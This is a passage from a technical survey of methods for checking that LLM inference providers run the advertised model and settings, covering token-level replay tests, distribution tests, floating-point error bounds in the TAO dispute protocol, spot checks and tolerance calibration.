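| 4-bit weights | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 92% |
| 4-bit weights, retuned | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 93% |
| fp8 KV cache | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 97% |
| fp8 KV cache, retuned | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 97% |

After retuning, the cross-entropy test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected both changes. Retuning can restore the average probability of the tokens, but Token-DiFR compares individual token choices under known noise. A different temperature also changes the weight of the noise, which can itself cause disagreements.

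In the table, the retuned averages are below the reference, so the attack lowered them too far. Karvonen and colleagues count only higher values as suspicious, and a test that also flagged low averages might have caught these two runs. That test probably wouldn't stop the attack, because a temperature between 0.89 and 1 would bring the 4-bit model's average closer to 0.50.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

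Other tests that need no seed compare many answers from the provider with many from the reference model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how alike two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They calculate the average similarity between pairs of provider answers, between pairs of reference answers, and between one answer from each side. The test statistic is

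provider pairs + reference pairs − 2 × mixed pairs.

If both sides run the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero. A large value means answers from the same side resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other side. The statistic is a form of maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt from the provider and ten from the reference model. Each answer had up to 50 tokens, for a total of up to 12,500 tokens from each source. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models, including quantized and watermarked versions. The test needs only the text of the answers, and each audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar. In summer 2024, it flagged 11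 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models.

A provider could notice someone asking the same question ten times, because this is unusual. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the provider only once and uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. The verifier uses the reference model to generate typically 100 answers to the same prompt. It scores every answer by finding each token's rank among the reference model's candidates and averaging the logarithms of these ranks.

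The test then ranks the provider's answer among the reference answers by score. If 30 of the 100 reference answers have lower scores, the provider's answer gets the value 0.30. Over many prompts, an honest provider's values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that tends to choose lower-ranked tokens would produce too many values near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how far the values depart from an even spread.

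Token-DiFR replaces the 100 reference answers with one prefill pass. Karvonen and colleagues also note that the rank test couldn't reliably detect 8-bit quantization, which Token-DiFR detects within a few thousand tokens. They argue that distribution tests can be manipulated too, but they tried their temperature attack only on average cross-entropy. Matching an entire distribution of ranks by changing one setting would be harder than matching an average.

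An honest provider may also differ from the reference in ways that have nothing to do with rounding. It may use another default temperature, penalize repeated words or add a standard system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these choices while detecting providers that send some requests to another model. It first finds a temperature T that best fits the whole batch of answers, then gives each answer the score

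z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ².

Here, sₜ is the cross-entropy of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance the reference model would produce at that position. The test flags the provider if more answers score above 3 than 16–19 honest configurations would explain.

With 200 requests, 10% of them sent to another model, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. For each of the 26 honest services tested, at most 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm. Adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues detected none of the 10% substitutions when required to accept the same honest configurations. API-TAIL also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model. It accepts fp8 weights and altered temperatures as honest, so it can't replace a test for quantization.

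Detection also depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares a small Qwen3 model in 16-bit precision with a 4-bit version. The test flagged 42% of the 4-bit model's answers on a prompt with many plausible answers, but only 6% on a prompt with few, barely above the false positive rate of about 5%. If a tenth of requests went to the 4-bit model, an auditor would need about 72 queries with the better prompt to detect it.

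### What the verifier needs from the provider

Like TOPLOC, Token-DiFR requires the model's weights and the full prompt, so the developer of a closed model can check its own servers but its customers can't. For an open model, the provider has to let customers set a seed for each request, as vLLM does. If the seed is recorded, a verifier can check any logged request later. The customer should choose the seed, because a provider that chose it could try many seeds and return whichever answer it preferred.

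The verifier must also know the advertised precision. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* applies Token-DiFR to models built to behave normally at full precision and maliciously once quantized. With a full-precision reference, the test also flagged harmless 4-bit models. When the reference used the same 4-bit format as the provider, the test flagged every malicious model and none of the harmless ones.

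Finally, the verifier needs the provider's sampling code, because the same seed gives different tokens under different sampling procedures. The Hugging Face library, for example, draws one random number u between 0 and 1 and lays the tokens' probabilities end to end. In the earlier example, A would cover the range from 0 to 0.681, B the range up to 0.988 and C the rest. If u is 0.680, the library picks A. If the provider claims a different token, the verifier can measure how far u is from that token's range, which is 0.001 for B and 0.308 for C. Karvonen and colleagues turn this distance into a score by estimating how likely numerical noise is to move u into the claimed token's range.

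For more complicated procedures, one suggested method is to add random noise to the verifier's logits, repeat the sampling 1,000 times and count how often the claimed token comes up.

### Speculative decoding

Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In the original version, if the draft model gives a token probability p and the large model gives it q, the engine accepts the token whenever q is at least p, and otherwise with probability q/p. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from all tokens, each weighted by max(q − p, 0). If it accepts all the proposals, it draws one extra token from the large model.

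With this version of speculative decoding, the answers follow the large model's probabilities exactly, but the engine uses its random numbers differently from ordinary Gumbel-Max sampling. An honest provider would therefore look as if it had used the wrong seed. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or an extra token. The verifier would then run both models over the answer and check each token by the rule for its type. Other versions of speculative decoding would need their own rules.

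Both sides would also have to agree on which random number belongs to which decision. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes an engine that calculates each number from the request's seed and the token's position, with separate sequences for proposals, acceptances and replacements. This saves time because different GPUs can produce the same numbers without sending them to each other, but a verifier could also reproduce them this way.

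A provider can also use the draft model without changing the final choice, by accepting a proposal only when the large model would have picked the same token with the shared noise. Ordinary Token-DiFR can check the result. The same check covers a provider that generates text with a cheaper model and then runs it through the right one. Song argues that if every final token follows the sampling rule, the provider has simply used speculative decoding. If the provider keeps tokens from the cheaper model that don't follow the rule, they raise its score.

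### Spot checks at temperature 0

Sampling at temperature 0 adds no noise, so the verifier needs no seed and only has to check whether each token has the highest logit. Anyone with the weights of an open model can do this today without the provider's help, and Karvonen and colleagues used temperature-0 requests to audit five commercial services. Cross-entropy works about as well as Token-DiFR here, because the provider can't adjust the temperature without departing from the request. The provider could search many answers for one with a low cross-entropy, but that would take extra time and computation.

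These checks are good at finding accidental faults, such as a wrong prompt template. But a dishonest provider can see the temperature of every request and could use the right model only when the temperature is 0.

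## Bounding the rounding error of each operation

The methods described so far take their tolerances from experiments, so an honest provider may fail the check if its GPU or kernel was not in the experiment. A tolerance can also be derived from floating-point arithmetic. Each correctly rounded operation has a known maximum error, so anyone can calculate a limit on the error of a whole sum.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computer-systems conference EuroSys, uses such limits to settle disputes over a provider's results. It divides a model into operators, single steps such as a matrix multiplication, and calculates a separate limit for every number an operator produces.

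### The error of one sum

The calculation starts from the unit roundoff u, the largest relative error that rounding to the nearest representable number can cause. In bf16, numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so rounding moves a value by at most 1, and u is 1/256, or 2⁻⁸. In fp32, which has 16 more mantissa bits, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. Every addition then gives

computed x + y = (x + y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

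Adding a third number brings in a second factor of this kind:

((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂).

In a sum of n terms, each term passes through at most k = n − 1 additions and collects at most k factors. As long as ku is below 1, their product differs from 1 by at most ku/(1 − ku), so

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ku/(1 − ku) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

The order of addition affects how many factors multiply each term, but the number never exceeds k. The verifier can therefore use this limit without knowing how the provider's kernel split the sum.

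This worst-case limit assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and pushes in the same direction. In practice, many of the errors cancel. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, treat them as independent random numbers with an average of zero. The total error then behaves like a random walk, whose distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. TAO's version replaces the factor ku/(1 − ku) with

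exp(λu√k + ku²/(1 − u)) − 1,

which is close to λu√k when u is small. This limit holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). Yao and colleagues set λ to 4, which gives a limit of about 4u√k and a probability of 99.93%.

Multiplying a hidden state of 4,096 entries by a weight matrix produces sums of 4,096 products. Each product goes through one multiplication and up to 4,095 additions, so k is 4,096. In fp32, the worst-case factor is about 0.00024 and the probabilistic factor about 0.000015, which is 16 times smaller. (For fewer than 16 operations, the worst-case limit is the smaller one.)

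Both factors multiply the sum of the absolute values, which can be much larger than the result because positive and negative products cancel. If the 4,096 products follow a bell curve centred on zero, the result is typically about 2% of that sum. The worst-case tolerance is then about 1.2% of the result, and the probabilistic tolerance is about 0.08%. Rounding the result to bf16 changes it by at most 0.4%, so a provider could do this undetected under the worst-case tolerance but would usually exceed the probabilistic one.

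### When rounding errors are not independent

Rounding errors are not random, since the same inputs always produce the same error. Ipsen and Zhou (2019) acknowledge this in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*. One of their two bounds does not assume that the errors are independent, and it still grows with the square root of n.

*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a paper on testing GPU kernels, gives an example in which the independence assumption fails badly. bf16 cannot represent 1 + 3/512, so the number is rounded to 1 + 4/512. If a program multiplies 4,096 ones by this number and adds the results, each term has the same error of 1/512, and the total is wrong by exactly 8. An error model that treats the 4,096 errors as independent allows an error of only 1.42 and rejects every honest run. TAO partly avoids this problem because it applies the square-root rule only to rounding errors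 made during a sum, and adds errors already present in the terms at their full size.

The 99.93% guarantee also applies to each output separately. An operator with 4,096 outputs could have about three outside the limit under that guarantee alone, and TAO counts even one as a violation. This should be rare, because real rounding errors are usually far below the limit. But Yao and colleagues describe the theoretical check as sound, meaning that it never rejects an honest result, and strictly only a worst-case limit can guarantee that.

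### From input to output: softmax

Most operators contain several steps, so TAO keeps an error limit for each value and updates it at every step. The new limit has two parts. One is the error in the step's inputs, multiplied by how strongly the result depends on them (the absolute value of the derivative). The other covers the rounding in the step itself and is usually u times the size of the result. For functions such as exponentials, TAO uses the maximum errors that Nvidia publishes.

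Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, shows how this works. The operator finds the largest score m, subtracts it from every score x to get z, calculates e = exp(z), adds up the exponentials to get S, and divides to get the probability y = e/S. If γ stands for the factor in the limit for a sum, the error limits are:

ε(z) = u(|x| + |m|)

ε(e) = e × ε(z) + 2ue

ε(S) = γS + (1 + γ) × the sum of all ε(e)

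ε(y) = ε(e)/S + e × ε(S)/S² + uy

The following table applies these formulas to the scores 2, 1 and 0. With only three terms, the worst-case factor is smaller than the probabilistic one, so γ is 2u.

| Step | Values | Error limits, in units of u |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the largest score | 0, −1, −2 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Take exponentials | 1, 0.368, 0.135 | 6, 1.8, 0.5 |
| Add them up | 1.503 | 11.4 |
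| Divide by the total | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 9.7, 3.3, 1.1 |

In fp32, 9.7u is about 0.0000006, so the verifier would accept a first probability within that distance of 0.665. This final limit is wider than necessary because the formula allows an error of 4u in subtracting the largest score from itself, even though the result is exactly zero.

Yao and colleagues wrote such templates for softmax and 35 other common operators. Operators that only move data, such as those that join or reshape lists of numbers, add no error.

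### Why the limits stop at one operator

The same procedure could continue through the whole model, with the limit on one operator's output becoming the input error of the next, but the limits would grow much faster than the actual errors. In a matrix multiplication, the signs of the input errors are unknown, so the calculation has to add their absolute values even though the values being summed largely cancel. If the result is 2% of the sum of absolute values, as in the example above, one multiplication can make the relative error limit 50 times larger. Starting from the unit roundoff of fp32, five such multiplications in a row would produce a limit larger than the value itself.

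A language model contains hundreds of matrix multiplications. Shortcuts that carry values past some of them would slow the growth of the error bound, but Yao and colleagues consider the approach impractical for deep models. They found that the measured differences between GPUs stay nearly constant from the first operator to the last.

Researchers who try to prove networks safe carry error intervals through whole models. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that such methods can correctly bound a network's exact output without bounding the output that floating-point hardware produces, which is the output a verifier needs to bound.

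TAO therefore requires both sides to agree on an operator's inputs before they compare its outputs. Any difference between two honest results must then come from rounding inside that operator.

### Finding the disputed operator

Before anyone uses the model, its owner converts it into a graph that lists every operator and its connections. The graphs in the tests had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. The owner publishes Merkle-tree hashes of the weights and the graph, along with thresholds for each operator, measured in runs on several GPUs.

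For each request, the provider publishes a hash that commits it to the model, the input and the output, along with details such as the GPU type and number format. The result becomes final if nobody disputes it within a set time. To check the result, a verifier reruns the whole model and can open a dispute if the outputs differ by more than the measured thresholds.

The provider then splits the graph into consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The verifier recomputes the slices and picks the first one whose output differs too much, thereby accepting everything before that slice, including its inputs. The provider splits the chosen slice again, and they repeat the process until the chosen slice contains only one operator.

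Suppose a model has eight operators, the provider altered the result of the sixth, and each round splits the disputed operators into two slices. In the first round, the verifier agrees with the output of operators 1 to 4 and picks 5 to 8. In the second, it picks 5 and 6, because the difference is already visible after the sixth. In the third, it agrees with the output of the fifth, which leaves only the sixth in dispute.

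The verifier now recomputes this operator from the agreed inputs. If any number lies outside the theoretical limit, the verifier can demand a proof that the provider's result is within it, and the provider loses without a valid one. If all the numbers lie inside the limit, the verifier can ask a committee to decide. Each member runs the one operator and compares the provider's output with the measured thresholds, and the majority decides. (A coordinator keeps the records and enforces the deadlines, and it also holds deposits that the losing side forfeits.)

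TAO's theoretical check is slightly too strict in principle. It allows the provider's result to differ from the reference by at most the theoretical limit, but that limit bounds how far each result can be from the exact one. Two honestly computed results with errors in opposite directions could therefore differ by up to twice the limit. This is unlikely to harm an honest provider, because the measured errors in the two language models tested were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

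That gap is also why TAO needs the committee. A provider could add a change hundreds of times larger than the usual noise and still pass the theoretical check. In attack tests on Qwen3-8B, a few changes that passed this check altered the predicted token, but none within the measured thresholds did. The theoretical check can catch larger changes without anyone having to trust the committee, but catching changes that pass it depends on an honest majority of committee members.

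### What a dispute costs

The next table shows what the search requires when every round divides the graph in two. The last column gives the verifier's computation during the search relative to one forward pass (running the model once from input to output).

| Model | Forward pass (billion operations) | Rounds | Search cost (forward passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 19 | 11 | 0.50–1.06 |
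| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 23 | 11 | 0.51–1.05 |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 485 | 13 | 0.46–1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 (image generator) | 802 | 12 | 0.39–1.24 |

If the verifier recomputes half of the remaining graph in each round, its total computation should be about one pass, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on approaches 1. The ratio varies because some operators need far more computation than others. Using more slices per round shortens the search. With 12 or more, a dispute over BERT-large took about three rounds instead of 11.

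These ratios cover only the search. The verifier has already run the whole model once to discover the problem, so it does 1.4 to 2.2 forward passes' worth of computation in total for a disputed result, excluding the work of judging the last operator.

When nobody objects, the provider's overhead is small. Yao and colleagues report that their deterministic settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. These settings fix random seeds and restrict Nvidia's libraries to repeatable kernels, but results still differ between GPU types, so the tolerance is still needed.

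The 0.3% figure comes from comparing two ways of running the model in fp32. A provider that now uses bf16 would also have to switch to fp32, which Yuan and colleagues found doubles memory use and running time.

### Long answers and near-ties

In the tests, Qwen3-8B predicted a single token. The 485 billion operations in the table correspond to an input of roughly 30 tokens, much shorter than the prompts and answers in real use. For longer answers, Yao and colleagues propose that the two sides first search for the earliest token where their computations differ, then for the operator where they differ within that token's computation. For a 2,000-token answer with two slices per round, this would add 11 rounds to the 13 in the table.

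They also propose a rule for near-ties, where a tolerated difference in the logits could change the chosen token. Both sides would treat the leading tokens as tied and choose between them by a method fixed in advance. But two honest parties can still disagree when the gap is close to the rule's threshold. If the rule applies to gaps below 0.01, one party's GPU may compute a gap of 0.0099, so that party applies the rule, while the other's computes 0.0101, so that party takes the leading token. TOPLOC and Token-DiFR avoid this problem by replaying the provider's own tokens.

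### What remains unshown for bf16 and fp8

The worst-case formula requires ku to be below 1, so it can fail in low precision. *Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Hallman, 2020) quotes Higham as noting that ku is below 1 in virtually any calculation in single precision (fp32) or double precision (64 bits). If a GPU kept its running total in bf16, however, ku would reach 1 after 256 operations. The table shows both factors for k = 4,096 if the whole sum uses the given format.

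| Format of the running total | u | Worst-case factor | Probabilistic factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.00024 | 0.000015 |
| fp16 | 2⁻¹¹ | −2 (meaningless) | 0.13 |
| bf16 | 2⁻⁸ | −1.07 (meaningless) | 1.9 |

The worst-case formula gives a negative number for fp16 and bf16 here, so it puts no limit on the size of the error. *Rounding Error Analysis of Mixed Precision Block Householder QR Algorithms* (2019) points out that even for a sum of only 1,024 products in fp16, the formula allows an error of 100%. *Beyond atol and rtol* instead uses the factor exp(nu), which is finite for every length, but for 4,096 terms in bf16 it is almost nine million. The probabilistic factor for bf16 is also useless, since it allows an error nearly twice the combined size of all the terms.

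The actual errors can be large too. When a program adds 4,096 ones in bf16, one at a time, the total stops growing at 256 because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so the result is 94% too low.

GPUs avoid this by keeping the total in fp32. The product of two bf16 numbers has at most 16 significant binary digits and fp32 holds 24, so the products need no rounding, as *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* (2019) explains. The fp32 limit would then apply to the additions. But after the final rounding to bf16, two honest runs can still give neighbouring bf16 numbers, which are up to 0.8% apart. This is ten times the probabilistic tolerance of 0.08% in the earlier example, and a tolerance wide enough to accept it would let a dishonest provider deviate by as much.

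TAO's formulas also assume that hardware rounds to the nearest number. Cankaya's simulator reproduces A100 tensor cores, which cut off the extra digits. Cutting off digits can cause twice the error of rounding to nearest, and it always moves a value towards zero, so the errors need not cancel as the square-root rule assumes. Yao and colleagues switched off TF32, a mode in which tensor cores multiply fp32 matrices at reduced precision. But serving in bf16 depends on tensor cores, so it would need a different limit.

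In fp8, the gap between neighbouring numbers is up to 12.5% of their value in the more precise variant. An engine that computes in fp8 rounds the activations before each matrix multiplication. If both sides scale identical activations in the same way, they get identical fp8 numbers. But fast kernels often combine this rounding with the calculation before it. A difference in the last digit of that calculation's result can then move an activation to the next fp8 number, so the tolerance has to allow for the whole gap.

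Yao and colleagues report no tests in bf16 or fp8, and their list of templates includes neither quantization nor the combined attention kernels that serving engines use. They would require providers to declare quantization, and would measure new thresholds for each declared configuration. This may well work, but their results don't show how wide those thresholds would be. They also expect undeclared quantization to fall far outside the theoretical limits, but their attack tests used small deliberate changes rather than quantization.

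Like TOPLOC, TAO works only if the model is open or the owner gives the auditor the weights. The verifier needs about as much computing power as the provider, but a committee member needs only enough to run one operator.

### Random checks of a committed run

A customer with little computing power could check a small part of the run instead. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a Merkle-tree hash of all the activations in a run. A hash of the correct weights is already public. The customer picks one number in the model's output at random, and the provider reveals it along with the activations and weights that produced it. The customer recalculates that number, then picks one of the revealed activations at random and checks it the same way, and so on back to the input. As in VeriLLM,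 the hashes stop the provider from changing its numbers afterwards.

Checking a few isolated activations would be less effective than checking a path, which covers every layer and ends at the customer's actual input. In the experiments, differences between models appeared mainly in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often miss them.

The formal protocol treats the model as a deterministic function and requires each recalculated activation to equal the committed one exactly. Anchuri and colleagues call their guarantee approximate, but they mean that the check may miss some cheating and is designed to catch outputs that are far from the correct one.

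Their experiments are less strict. In an attack test on a small three-layer network, they suggest accepting differences of up to 0.0001 so that floating-point errors don't cause honest runs to fail. They did not derive this threshold from the arithmetic or from differences between GPUs. It would not suit a model served in bf16, because neighbouring bf16 numbers above 1/64 are more than 0.0001 apart, so a difference in the last digit would fail the check.

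A second protocol resolves disputes between two servers, at least one of which is honest. Like TAO, it repeatedly halves the section of the computation it is searching until it finds the first disagreement. But it requires activations and hashes to match exactly, so the search could stop at a harmless rounding difference long before it reached the dishonest step. The protocol therefore needs exactly reproducible computation, a requirement TAO is designed to avoid.

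For Llama 2 7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on the same machine. The customer receives about 3.4 megabytes and checks them in 12 milliseconds. The provider must reveal some of its weights and activations, but the customer never needs the whole model.

Anchuri and colleagues tested whether the method could distinguish the chat version of Llama 2 7B from the base version, using 25 short texts. The average difference between activations rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge activations by optimisation, and every attempt left measurable differences. They leave quantized models to future work and warn that a provider could exploit the rounding errors of low precision.

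A provider can also cheat more simply, by running the right model and changing one number. If a layer has N numbers, checking a single random path detects the change with a probability of at most 1/N. Llama 2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so a provider that raised one logit to change the answer would escape detection 31,999 times out of 32,000. A 95% chance of detection would require about 96,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge the 1/N limit and claim protection mainly against providers that substitute a different model.

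The exact comparison would be easier to fix. Each step recalculates one activation from inputs the provider has committed to, as TAO does at the end of a dispute, so rounding errors from earlier layers don't affect the result. In fp32, the customer could accept a sum of 4,096 products if it lies within 0.00024 times the sum of their absolute values. Honest providers could then use different GPUs, but dishonest ones would get the same wide margin that led Yao and colleagues to add measured thresholds.

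## Setting the tolerance

Limits derived from floating-point arithmetic let through changes far larger than ordinary noise, so verifiers usually measure the noise instead. They run the reference configuration many times on machines they trust, record how much the results differ, and set the tolerance just above those differences. The resulting tolerance depends on which runs they count as honest and how they combine thousands of small differences into one number.

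### The steps of a calibration

A verifier would work through these steps in order:

1. Write down the reference configuration, including the software versions and the prompt template.
2. Decide which departures from it count as honest, such as another type of GPU or a different number of GPUs.
3. Run every honest set-up on trusted machines, with prompts that resemble the real traffic, and replay the answers on the reference configuration.
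4. Turn the differences into one number per check, using as many tokens per check as the live service will.
5. Choose a target false positive rate and set the tolerance so that only this share of honest checks exceeds it.
6. Test the tolerance on prompts and hardware that played no part in the calibration, and on deliberate faults.

Setting the threshold takes a lot of data. If the verifier sets it at the largest value from n honest checks, a new honest check will exceed it with an average probability of 1/(n + 1), or 1% for 99 checks. But an unlucky set of 99 could give a much higher false-positive rate. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, the verifier needs 299 checks, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For a rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

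If each check averages 10,000 tokens, 299 checks take about three million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues collected about 630,000 tokens for each vLLM set-up of Qwen3-30B-A3B and kept half of them for testing, enough for 31 separate batches of 10,000. Four set-ups give about 125 batches, so a 1% false positive rate is about one batch. More batches than that would have to share tokens. Karvonen and colleagues suggest fitting a parametric model (a curve of a known shape) to estimate such low rates more precisely.

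They also split their data by token, so tokens from the same answer could end up in both the training half and the test half. The results therefore don't show how well a threshold carries over to new prompts. The published tests of TOPLOC, Token-DiFR and TAO used the same GPU types as calibration did, so they don't establish whether a threshold works on new hardware.

Testing on deliberate faults matters because a weak check can still have a low error rate. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a test suite that had no false positives or false negatives in 8,232 cases. But no check detected four of the five kinds of fault in the last stage of the kernels, which scales and rounds the sums, even when the faults corrupted every number in the output. These misses did not count as false negatives because each check was scored against a list of the faults it was expected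 to catch.

### Three ways to choose the threshold

TOPLOC (Ong et al.) uses one set of limits for all models. In bf16, the highest values from honest runs were 28 exponent mismatches, a mean mantissa difference of 6.3 and a median mantissa difference of 4. The limits are 38, 10 and 8, which are 1.4 to 2 times as high.

This rule is simple and needs no examples of cheating, but one unusual set-up can determine the limit. The 28 mismatches came from answers generated with FlashAttention 2, a fast attention kernel, and no other combination of GPUs and kernels produced more than 20. Without the FlashAttention runs, the same proportional margin would have given a limit of 27, and the worst FlashAttention run would have failed even though it was honest.

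Karvonen and colleagues instead train a classifier for each model and each type of fault. They clip the Token-DiFR scores at a chosen cap and average them over a batch. This average is the classifier's only input, so the classifier amounts to a threshold on one number. They judge it by how many altered batches it detects while rejecting at most 1% of honest ones.

For TAO, Yao and colleagues calibrated every operator in a model separately. They ran 50 inputs on four types of GPU, the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100, and compared each operator's outputs for every pair of GPUs. For each comparison, they sorted the differences by size and recorded 22 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. They did this for both absolute differences and differences relative to the size of the values, which gives 44 numbers per operator. The tolerance for each percentile is 3 times its largest value across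 the 300 comparisons (six pairs of GPUs on 50 inputs).

Suppose that across the 300 comparisons, the largest median difference is 2 millionths and the largest single difference (the 100th percentile) is 20 millionths. Tripling these gives limits of 6 and 60 millionths. If a provider shifts every output by 10 millionths, the median difference exceeds 6 millionths and the provider fails the check. A limit on the largest difference alone would miss the shift, because no single difference exceeds 60 millionths.

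The factor of 3 has to cover errors larger than those seen in the 50 inputs. Without it, a new input from the same source would have up to a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding any given limit, and each operator has 44 limits. Yao and colleagues tested whether 50 inputs are enough by tracking the running median of each percentile as they added inputs. For nine in ten operators, the median drifted by at most about 5%. But the limits depend on the maximum, which is less stable than the median and can only rise as inputs are added.

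| | TOPLOC | Token-DiFR | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number compared | exponent mismatches and mantissa differences of 128 activations | average clipped score of a batch | 44 error percentiles |
| Honest runs | three GPU set-ups, three attention kernels | up to five set-ups per model | six pairs of GPU types, 50 inputs |
| Tolerance | 1.4–2 times the worst honest value (bf16) | set by a classifier, judged at 1% false positives | 3 times the worst honest value |
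| One tolerance covers | all models in one precision | one model and one type of fault | one operator of one model |
| Needs examples of cheating | no | yes | no |

A percentile is a steadier basis for a tolerance than a maximum, because extra data makes the percentile more exact but tends to raise the maximum. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) sets the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of a correct kernel's errors. In tests on one consumer GPU, this rule flagged 82.4% of runs with faulty kernels, 9.3 percentage points more than the looser tolerances it replaced. It also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs (1.1%), while the looser tolerances rejected none.

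### The price of a broad definition of honest

A verifier that accepts several kinds of hardware has to set its tolerance from their combined noise, so the noisiest set-up limits what the check can detect. The effect is clearest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model. The table gives its Token-DiFR scores from Karvonen and colleagues, who always replayed the answers on a single H200. The last column counts tokens that the verifier's top-k or top-p filter removes.

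| Provider's run | Average score | Score exceeded by 1% of tokens | Score exceeded by 0.1% of tokens | Filtered tokens per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 (reference) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Four H200s | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 11 |
| Four A100s | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 12 |
| One A100 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 4.02 | 11 |
| One H200, Hugging Face library | 0.06 | 2.26 | 5.24 | 24 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 40 |
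| Bug: 1% of tokens picked at random from the top 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 31 |
| fp8 KV cache | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.80 | 40 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 1.35 | 3.07 | 114 |

When provider and verifier both use one H200, honest scores are almost all zero, so even a small rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 is detectable. Once the verifier also accepts the other three vLLM set-ups, it can no longer distinguish that change from honest runs. Even with 10,000 tokens, the AUC for false positive rates below 1% was 0.4975, the normal value for a test that detects nothing. The overall AUC was 0.77, about what we would expect if the altered run scored higher than three of the honest set-ups and lower than the single A100.

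The sampling bug that picks from the top two candidates also became undetectable with the average score. Cross-entropy still detected both faults, since a higher temperature directly makes less likely tokens more common. Token-DiFR still detected 4-bit weights, a wrong seed and the fp8 cache, although detecting the cache took up to 10,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face library out of this pool. The averages and percentiles of its scores in the table are larger than those for the fp8 cache and even for 4-bit weights. When they added it to the pool, the fp8 cache also became hard to detect. Four-bit weights remained easy to detect, perhaps because they cause far more tokens to fall outside the filters.

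The single A100 stayed in the pool but raises a similar difficulty. Its average score equals that of the fp8 cache, and its largest scores are higher. A verifier that accepts the A100 but not the fp8 cache therefore needs a statistic that distinguishes the two sources of error.

Pooling weakens the check much less for some models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score that 0.1% of tokens exceed was between 0.12 and 0.15 in all five honest set-ups, including Hugging Face, but 1.11 with an fp8 cache. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the mixture-of-experts design or the current software causes the larger differences in the 30-billion-parameter model, so a verifier has to measure the differences between honest set-ups for each model it checks.

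A pooled false positive rate can also be unfair to some honest providers. If four set-ups contribute equally to the pool and only the single A100 crosses the threshold, a 1% pooled rate means a 4% rate for providers using that set-up. The verifier could instead set the threshold so that even the noisiest accepted set-up stays below 1%, but the check would then detect less on every other set-up.

The alternative is to keep a separate calibration for each set-up and use the one for the provider's set-up. This restores the sensitivity of the matched test, but the verifier needs access to the same hardware and has to know what the provider really used. A provider with an H200 could claim to have an A100 and gain a wider tolerance.

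### Clipping and averaging

After scoring every token, the verifier has to combine the scores. Averaging works well for detecting faults that affect many tokens slightly, but a few very large scores from honest inference can make the average vary so much that the verifier misses such a fault. Clipping the scores reduces this variation, but it also hides faults that produce only a few large scores.

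Suppose that rounding gives 2% of honest tokens a score of 0.2 and 0.1% a score of 5, while the rest score zero. Quantization gives another 3% of tokens a score of 0.4, and a sampling bug gives another 0.2% a score of 5. The table compares the plain average with one that caps scores at 0.5. The last column shows how many tokens it takes for the rise in the average to be as large as the average's typical random variation, calculated as (standard deviation / rise)². Reliable detection takes several times as many.

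| Fault | Cap | Rise in the average | Standard deviation with the fault | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | none | 0.012 | 0.17 | 210 |
| Quantization | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.075 | 39 |
| Sampling bug | none | 0.010 | 0.27 | 750 |
| Sampling bug | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 1,500 |

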